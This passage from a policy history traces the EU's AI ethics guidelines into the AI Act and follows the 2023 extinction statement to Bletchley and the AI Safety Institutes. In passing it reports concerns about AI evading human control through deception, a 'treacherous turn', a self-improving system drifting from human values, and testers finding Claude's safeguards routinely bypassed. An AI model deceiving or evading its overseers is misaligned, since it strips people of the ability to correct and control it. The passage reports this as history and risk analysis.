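Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's few ethicists, signed the guidelines and then attacked them in public. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta, gives the most detailed version of his account. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to work out what nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed the group to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final text.

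Metzinger was already complaining about the guidelines before they were published. In *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), his slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March, the last day of the group's final meeting, he called them "strongly industry-dominated". In April he accused the group's backers of ethics washing, by which he meant that companies, and sometimes governments, prolong ethical debate to delay or avoid binding rules. In extracts from his article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best in the world on the subject.

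The membership figures give the charge some support. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies, or 26 including trade associations, against four experts in ethics and ten organisations for consumers and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told them that industry members played down the risks. She named the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the red lines. A later investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, reported that the Commission had refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It noted that Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had pushed for red lines from inside the group, also took money from technology companies.

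Smuha replies partly on procedural grounds. Under the consensus rule, no bloc could impose its views, and no member, including Metzinger, used the right to dissent. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a consensus rule also lets a determined minority keep things out, which is what Metzinger accuses industry of doing.

Her argument about the text is stronger. The final guidelines call certain rights, such as human dignity, absolute, and advise against proceeding with a system in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger's own slides acknowledge that such situations can arise. With a red line, a company knows in advance that it may not score citizens, whereas under the final wording the company itself has to judge whether its product allows an acceptable trade-off.

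Smuha argues that critics who accused the group of ethics washing were blaming it for the instructions it was given. An expert group cannot make law, and the Commission had asked this one for non-binding guidelines. In its second report, published on 26 June 2019, the group recommended exploring binding rules for its "critical concerns" and considering mandatory traceability, auditing and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. In a reply to Smuha in the same law journal, Molavi (2019) still insisted that enforceable law and effective red lines had to come next.

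Three of the four red lines that the group would not put into voluntary guidelines returned, in full or in part, in binding law. The AI Act bans social scoring. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The fourth red line, autonomous weapons, falls outside the Act, which exempts military uses. Ethics washing, in the sense of talk about ethics preventing regulation, did not happen here. It is harder to rule out that the talk delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines in time, but its second report still appeared by the June deadline, so the pause can't have caused much delay.

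Metzinger also objected that "trustworthy AI" is conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. The guidelines try to answer this by applying the term to the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. That answers the philosophical point reasonably well, but it does less about his practical worry that reliable AI would make an untrustworthy company better at behaving badly.

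### What happened to the long-term passage

Industry seems less likely to be responsible for the group's other famous deletion, a section of the December draft on "potential longer-term concerns". The draft described the section as highly controversial among the members. Its three examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The draft said that the probability of harm might be very low but the harm could be very high, so Europe should spend resources on reducing the uncertainty.

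The members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting. Smuha writes that most agreed it was important to assess long-term risks, but disagreed about whether these were examples of them. She adds that opinions on this and other contentious questions often did not divide by whether members came from industry, academia or campaign groups. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports this, since they say the members who threatened to leave if the passage stayed were two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum.

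The final guidelines keep a short paragraph saying that long-term concerns deserve regular assessment because their impact could be so high, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the cut when they write that the section disappeared completely except for a footnote. The footnote lists general AI, consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence as possible examples, and adds that many people find them unrealistic. The final guidelines dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might come to have the wrong goals, along with the call for resources. Haggstrom (2019), a mathematician, had helped Metzinger with passages that went unused, and shared his disappointment in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

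The draft made the section easy to attack by combining three very different ideas. CEC (2019), a European confederation of managers, objected in the consultation to any suggestion that machines could be conscious or have rights, because it thought this contradicted a human-centred approach. One can accept that objection and still worry about a self-improving system with the wrong goals. The final text put all the examples in one footnote and dismissed them in the same way.

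### Turning advice into a bill

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, which sets out policy options for consultation. It proposed the bill about 500 days after she took office.

The Commission began to treat the seven requirements differently in its White Paper. Drawing on feedback about the guidelines, it wrote that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI only, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification. The first five correspond to parts of the guidelines,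 but none of the six corresponds to the guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

Two months later, two ethicists from the expert group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Their article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, reported that many of the group's members were disappointed. Parliament was impatient too. In October 2020, it adopted a report containing the full text of the AI ethics law it wanted the Commission to propose (European Parliament, 2020).

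The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI by risk. It would ban a few practices, allow high-risk systems on conditions, require some others, such as chatbots, to be identified as AI, and leave the rest almost free of new obligations. A system would count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a medical device, or if its purpose was on a list that included hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and assisting judges. The Commission's impact assessment assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

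For these systems, the Commission adopted the approach of product-safety law, which the EU had applied to goods such as toys and lifts for decades. The law sets general requirements for a product, and European standards bodies write the technical details. A manufacturer that follows the official standards can presume that its product complies. Before selling the product, the manufacturer checks that it complies, either by itself or through an independent inspection company called a notified body, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can later test products on sale and order a recall.

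A high-risk AI system goes through the same steps, but the ethics requirements replace the general safety requirements. For most of the listed uses, companies may check their own systems without a notified body.

The EU had good reasons to write the Act as product regulation. It has no general power to legislate on ethics, but it can harmonise the rules for products sold in its single market. Some of the guidelines also already described properties that somebody could test before a product goes on sale, such as "AI systems need to be resilient and secure". A notified body could not certify a broader principle like "AI systems should benefit all human beings".

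The drawback of using product law was that it mainly deals with manufacturers and inspectors, not with the people a product affects, such as someone denied a loan by a bank's software. The 2021 proposal gave those people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Lawmakers added both rights before the Act passed, and they also required public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems.

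The EU took two years to turn the guidelines into a proposed law, then three years and three months to negotiate it and bring it into force. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, the member states settled their position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, by which time they had also added rules for general-purpose AI models. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the member states approved it on 21 May, and the Act was signed on 13 June.

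### What became of the seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the core requirements for high-risk systems. The table compares the seven requirements from 2019 with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary, or left to other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can monitor, override and stop the system | The broader aim of empowering users |
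| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management; Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible | Privacy, which data protection law already covered |
| Transparency | Article 11: technical documentation; Article 12: automatic logs; Article 13: instructions for the organisation using the system | Most explanation of how systems work to the general public |
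| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias; Article 16: accessibility for disabled people | Diverse design teams and consultation of those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Nothing in Articles 9 to 15 | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 again; Article 17: a quality management system | Compensation, which liability law covers |

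Human oversight is the clearest case of an ethical principle becoming an engineering requirement. The guidelines had called for "proper oversight mechanisms". Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, disregard its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

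These articles pass the test for a binding rule. They specify who must act, chiefly the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A large company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German commission on safety standards, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, though the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

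The EU AI Act did least to adopt the requirement for societal and environmental well-being, the only one the group had added after its draft. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include reducing the environmental impact of AI. The guidelines had also asked developers to consider future generations, other living beings and the effects on society and democracy, but the Act's high-risk requirements include no general duty to do so.

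The greater loss was in scope, which a table of requirements doesn't show. The expert group wrote its guidelines for every AI system, but the Act makes the corresponding requirements compulsory only for high-risk ones. For all other systems, Article 95 only encourages companies to apply them. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, so the requirements would remain optional for at least 85%. In 2023 Parliament proposed an article requiring everyone covered by the law to use their "best efforts" to follow a set of general principles, nearly all from the guidelines. The negotiators dropped it. Instead, Recital 27 of the Act lists all seven of the guidelines' principles and calls them non-binding. Courts can use a recital to interpret the law, but nobody can be fined for ignoring one.

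The protections that remained in the AI Act would give defendants much more than those scored by COMPAS in Broward County had. A program that helped European judges estimate whether a defendant would reoffend would very probably be high-risk, and it would be illegal if it predicted crime from a person's profile or personality alone. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would have had to look for biases in its data, keep logs, and tell the courts how accurate the scores were, including for particular groups where appropriate. A defendant could ask the court to explain what part the score played in its decision.

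The Act would not have settled the argument with ProPublica over whether scores should have equal error rates across groups or mean the same for every group. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them, but it does not specify which of these standards to use. The word "fairness" had left this choice open in the principles documents, and the Act left it to standards bodies, companies and eventually judges.

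### Did the guidelines make the difference?

Most ethics principles seem to have changed very little in government. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) found few clear policy shifts traceable to a particular set of principles. She thought this might be because most of the documents were less than two years old, but she also considered that such principles might have reached their limit. The EU guidelines were her main exception. Writing before the Commission published its bill, she noted that its plans already based legal obligations for high-risk systems on the guidelines' seven requirements.

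In the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Commission stated that the minimum requirements derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Together with the 2019 policy paper, the White Paper and Recital 27, the memorandum documents a continuous link from the guidelines to the Act, which is much better evidence of influence than a few matching words. These documents don't show that everything in Articles 9 to 15 came from the guidelines. Product-safety law already required risk management and technical documentation for medical devices, and the Commission would probably have required them for AI without any advice from ethicists. Product law alone would have been least likely to supply the requirements for human oversight and checks for biased data.

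Stix, who had worked as the group's coordinator, attributes its success to its wide range of members, public feedback on a draft, and practical tools to go with the principles. All of these may have helped, but she draws the lesson from one successful case. The European Commission, which had asked for the guidelines, also had the right to propose the law, an advantage that a university or company cannot gain through consultation. Its incoming president had publicly promised legislation before the trial of the guidelines was finished.

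## How did extinction risk reach heads of government in 2023?

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, did more than any other head of government in 2023 to put the risk argument on the official agenda. In May he discussed existential threats with the heads of three leading AI companies. In November he hosted a summit where 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models. Governments took much more notice of the shorter of two public appeals published that spring.

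### From the pause letter to Downing Street

The first appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter is dated 22 March but became news on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. Bengio signed that day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, his research institute.

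The letter's signatories drew on arguments about both AI risk and AI ethics. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and then whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Their footnote on the evidence lists Bostrom's book and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Gebru accused the letter's backers of promoting a science-fiction scenario at the expense of problems that AI was already causing.

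Besides the pause, the letter called for seven new policies: dedicated regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, ways to identify AI-made content, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. No leading laboratory paused. In mid-April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023).

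*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes how the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill literally everyone on Earth.

The British government was meanwhile preparing to spend money on the new models, largely for economic reasons. On 24 April it announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of data that can be used for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT.) In the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" British capability, spending on infrastructure and public services, and the first trials within six months. They also called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, but mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt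 systems they did not trust. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, following the example of the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, who now ran the AI company Anthropic. In a joint statement issued the same day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement does not meet the test for a mention, because it neither describes an AI that surpasses people nor explains how they might lose control of it. But Downing Street had now used the word "existential" in a text of its own, six days before the more famous of the two appeals came out.

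The fullest account of the 24 May meeting is TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies partly on two people with knowledge of it. In this account, after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That declaration was not public until 30 May. Sunak may have heard about it early, since its organisers had been circulating it privately, or TIME's informants may have merged two conversations. The official statement confirms only that existential threats came up at the meeting, not who raised them or why.

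### Twenty-two words

The second appeal was one sentence long. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested that a single sentence would attract wider agreement than a letter.

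Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the choice to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Experts who were worried about powerful AI disagreed about the particular dangers and about what to do, and a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A little arithmetic shows how quickly extra demands can cost signatures. Suppose that 90% of the people you approach would accept any given demand, and that their objections are independent of each other. The pause letter made eight demands, counting the pause, and the share of people who would accept all eight is

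0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The true loss would be smaller, because someone who dislikes regulation will object to several demands at once, and because people sign letters they only mostly agree with. Still, the calculation helps explain why Altman could criticise the letter in April and sign the sentence in May.

The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, as they stated in the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers who fear extinction but expect their colleagues to laugh have a reason to keep quiet, so a profession can stay silent about a fear that many of its members share. A public list of names ends that silence even if nobody changes their mind. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement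 was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

The statement therefore gave officials hardly any evidence about the danger itself. They learned who was worried but not why. That was still a good reason to look into a question they couldn't judge for themselves.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then circulated among the large AI companies. More than 350 people had signed by 30 May, and the center checked each signature by email or personal contact. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a US congressman, and a former president of Estonia. Neither Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter,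 nor anyone from Meta's leadership signed.

The 2023 statement warned of extinction but, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out, it did not identify the risks, estimate how severe they were, propose a remedy or name anyone responsible for one. It did not mention superintelligence or loss of control either, so a biologist who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as a philosopher who feared a treacherous turn. The 2015 letter from Puerto Rico had accommodated different views in the opposite way, by calling for research and leaving superintelligence to an attachment.

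Meyer thought this vagueness suited the companies, because the sentence made their technology look powerful without calling for any action that could limit their options. That is plausible for the executives, who risked little by signing, but it doesn't explain why Hinton signed, or why many academics with no AI company to promote did. Altman was also asking for rules at the time. He supported licences for the developers of the largest models, and in the week of the Downing Street meeting he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Critics could reply that large companies cope with licences better than small ones do.

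Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. He was right in principle, but ministers' time and places at a summit are limited, and critics made the same complaint again in the autumn.

Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. At the White House, a reporter asked about extinction again, and this time "no one laughed", according to the newsletter *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*. Jean-Pierre's tone had changed more than American policy had. She said that AI was very powerful and that its risks had to be mitigated before people could seize its opportunities, an answer that could apply to almost any danger from AI.

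### Britain calls a summit

On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. In the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials noted that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. Because officials cited a specific, recent outside text when announcing a decision, this is good evidence that the statement had influence, but it doesn't prove that the statement caused the summit. If TIME's account is right, Sunak invited the three chief executives to a summit on 24 May, six days before the statement, which then gave him a public reason for holding it.

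Sunak also had other reasons. On his way to see President Biden, he was hoping for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). In the same press release, officials praised the speed that leaving the EU allowed and announced that the American company Palantir would base its European AI work in London. Leadership on safety was partly a way to attract business, though a government can want that and also be concerned about the risk.

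In a speech to the technology industry in London on 12 June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Six days later the government appointed the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus for the taskforce before the summit. Eight weeks earlier ministers had presented the taskforce's £100 million mainly as a way to get AI into British businesses and public services. On 7 September they renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told Parliament. "Frontier AI" means the most capable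 general-purpose models at a given time.

### What governments agreed that autumn

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) to the European Parliament on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen read out all 22 words of the extinction statement and credited them to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then called for an international scientific panel on AI, like the IPCC for climate change, and for quick adoption of the AI Act, which her Commission had proposed more than two years earlier for reasons other than extinction risk.

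Apart from quoting the experts, she said in this passage only that the threats from AI are very real and that the time to guide the technology is running out. That falls short of accepting the risk argument. Strictly, she didn't even mention the argument, since the sentence she read out describes neither a superintelligence nor a loss of control. The statement was short, which had helped it collect signatures and also let politicians repeat it without taking a position on how the danger would arise.

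The American government was more specific. On 30 October, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, mostly about subjects like privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. One part covered models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about their training of such models and the results of their safety tests. Until officials worked out a better definition, this requirement applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

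The third example is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it helped define which companies had a legal duty to tell the government what their tests had found. A company could still release a model that had failed every test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The pause letter's signatories had asked governments to track powerful systems and large pools of computing power. The order introduced similar tracking seven months later, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the letter influenced it.

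Two days after Biden signed the order, delegations met at Bletchley Park for a two-day summit. They agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day, 1 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. The EU also took part, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

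The Declaration begins with ethics principles. Governments wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and listed fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy among the matters to address. They then turned to frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They warned that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what such models can do. Governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

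The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Chace, a writer on AI, thought the text "tiptoes right up to the edge", but catastrophe and extinction are different, because humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed a great many people. The Declaration also compares frontier models only with other models, never with people, so it includes the control problem but not superintelligence. Still, the governments stated the concern about control as their own view and did not attribute it to experts, so they had accepted half the argument, 112 months after *Superintelligence* came out. Britain had gone further on its own in 2021, when it referred to AGI in writing. The new development in 2023 was the number of governments that signed, and above all that both China and the United States did.

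The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration committed to rather little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, mostly through existing forums, and noted that each country's approach might differ. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country based on them. These policies covered more openness by companies, better tests, and more expertise inside government.

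Chace also wrote that no country's leader had raised existential risk before the summit, which overlooks Sunak's meeting in May. Some prominent leaders also missed Bletchley, which weakens the claim that it won over the world's leaders. Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris, and neither Emmanuel Macron of France nor Olaf Scholz of Germany came.

### Who was missing from the discussion

On 30 October, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. They complained that it would be held behind closed doors, focus on speculative dangers from models that a few companies were building, and give those companies a large say while excluding workers and communities already affected by AI. A government spokesperson replied that the guests would include governments, companies, academics and civil society, and were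 the right mix for the discussion.

The critics were partly right about present harms. The Declaration calls issues such as bias and privacy "critically important", but nearly all the work it promises concerns frontier AI. Defenders of the summit could fairly reply that other forums already dealt with present harms. The OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had all adopted ethics principles by then, and the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, whereas hardly any international body was working on loss of control. Chace went further and called it absurd to think that technology companies had promoted existential risk to distract people from the harm they were doing. The summit's defence doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can sincerely fear a future danger and still find it convenient that politicians are discussing it instead of present harms.

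The complaint about companies looks stronger in hindsight, because Sunak had privately negotiated access to unreleased models with three chief executives, and the government could inspect only what they allowed.

### Two institutes

On the second day of the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a permanent successor to the taskforce, still chaired by Hogarth. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test models before and after release, do basic safety research, and share information. It would cover risks from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called most unlikely but extreme. Officials also wrote that companies should not be "marking their own homework".

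The British institute is the earliest clear case of uptake at the institution level because it had that founding text, a staff and a budget. The taskforce had done safety research since June, but the official announcements that set it up did not mention loss of control.

The American government announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit, a day before Britain launched its own (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). The two institutes had similar names and goals but very different resources.

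| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A taskforce that had been recruiting for four months | A new body within NIST, the federal standards agency |
| Money | An initial £100 million | Roughly a tenth as much, by TIME's estimate |
| Access to unreleased models | A promise from three companies, announced in June 2023 | Signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 |
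| Power to compel companies | None | None |

TIME found the American staff working in mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado. The British institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had priority on a new national supercomputer. Krueger spent six months helping to set up the British institute and left in early 2024. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he later called many of the methods in use "silly". The American institute's great advantage was that most of the leading companies were under American jurisdiction. In October 2024 Biden instructed it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests.

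British officials spent the summer and autumn of 2023 finding out what "early or priority access" meant. They asked the companies for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The weights would have let testers examine a model's internal workings on government computers. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials withdrew the request and privately conceded that it was a mistake. Their testers would instead send questions to models running on the companies' computers.

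A company that could watch the tests could train a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep records of the institute's tests or ask individual testers who they were. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked about a harmless one that took the same skills to make.

The institute tested 16 models in its first year, as its director and chief technology officer reported in *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung). It used three main methods:

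- Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick measure of its abilities.
- In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat try to get dangerous help from the model.
- Uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Volunteers, such as novices or computer science students, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, to see whether it improves their performance.

At least three of the 16 were frontier models that the companies had not yet released: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people told TIME that the testers found no significant, previously unknown risks in Gemini Ultra. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude and found that it was the best model they had tried at software tasks that could speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get round its safeguards.

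None of these results certifies a model as safe, and Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses a model. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not yet good enough to rule out all risks. The lack of access to the weights matters most for the risk that Bostrom described. Red-teaming can reveal whether a model will help make a weapon, but not whether it is planning a treacherous turn, even if the tests are kept secret from the company. Examining the model's internal workings might reveal such a plan, although researchers in 2023 could interpret very little of what they found there.

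The institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. Irving said it was hard not to stay on friendly terms with companies under "a purely voluntary regime". He was describing the job, but critics of Bletchley had worried about much the same thing.

### Seoul and the network

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. Each company also promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The 16 included Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each company would set its own threshold and judge whether its models had reached it, and there was no penalty for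 breaking the promise.

Governments also described the risk more precisely in Seoul than at Bletchley, where they had written only of "issues of control". Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. Ilott and Leung report that the text singled out help with chemical and biological weapons, and models' potential ability to evade human oversight. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul text. A few days before the Seoul meeting, Bengio and a team of experts had published an interim scientific report on AI safety, with advice from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. This group was the nearest thing yet to the panel that von der Leyen had asked for, and the British institute provided its secretariat.

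Other governments quickly copied the institutes. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible. By November, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea had joined them in an international network of ten institutes or equivalent offices. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump's election victory put the American institute's future in doubt.

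## How did loss of control enter the EU AI Act?

The European Commission can compel AI companies to act, unlike the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that make the largest general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and lawmakers gave loss of control as one example. The Commission's bill of April 2021 had contained no such rules. Lawmakers then argued about general-purpose AI for two years, mainly over bias, copyright and which companies should bear the cost of compliance. They added the words about control in the last days of the negotiation.

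### A bill that sorted AI by purpose

The Commission's bill classed AI systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A language model that could screen applicants, write advertisements and answer medical questions had no single purpose, so it did not fit the scheme. *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the omission to timing, because the bill came before the first public generative AI tools. That is a little generous to the Commission, because OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3 to developers the year before the bill.

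Slovenia tried to settle the matter in the model makers' favour. In November 2021, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, it circulated a new Article 52a. Under this article, selling a general-purpose system would not "as such" trigger any of the law's requirements, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The law would apply only when somebody used the system for a high-risk purpose.

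France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French text of 13 May deleted Article 52a and extended the Act to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The makers of these systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves. In the draft, the Council of the EU (2022) justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", the chain of companies from the maker of a model to the seller of a finished product. That justification does not depend on concerns about superintelligence.

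The member states kept the French approach in their common position of 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the Commission to work out the detailed requirements later.

### Two campaigns for the same rule

The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this change since the first draft. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) reported the French text under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and said the institute had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. He hoped the rules would help with current risks and create a culture of safety as AI systems became more powerful.

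The institute's case to legislators that month hardly touched on the long term. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) focuses on small firms that would have to make someone else's model comply with the law, on GPT-3's bias against Muslims, and on a GPT-3 chatbot that advised suicide. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The institute also asked for much more than France had offered, including that an independent notified body inspect every general-purpose system before sale. Jones's headline shows that the institute and France agreed on scope, but not that the institute had persuaded France.

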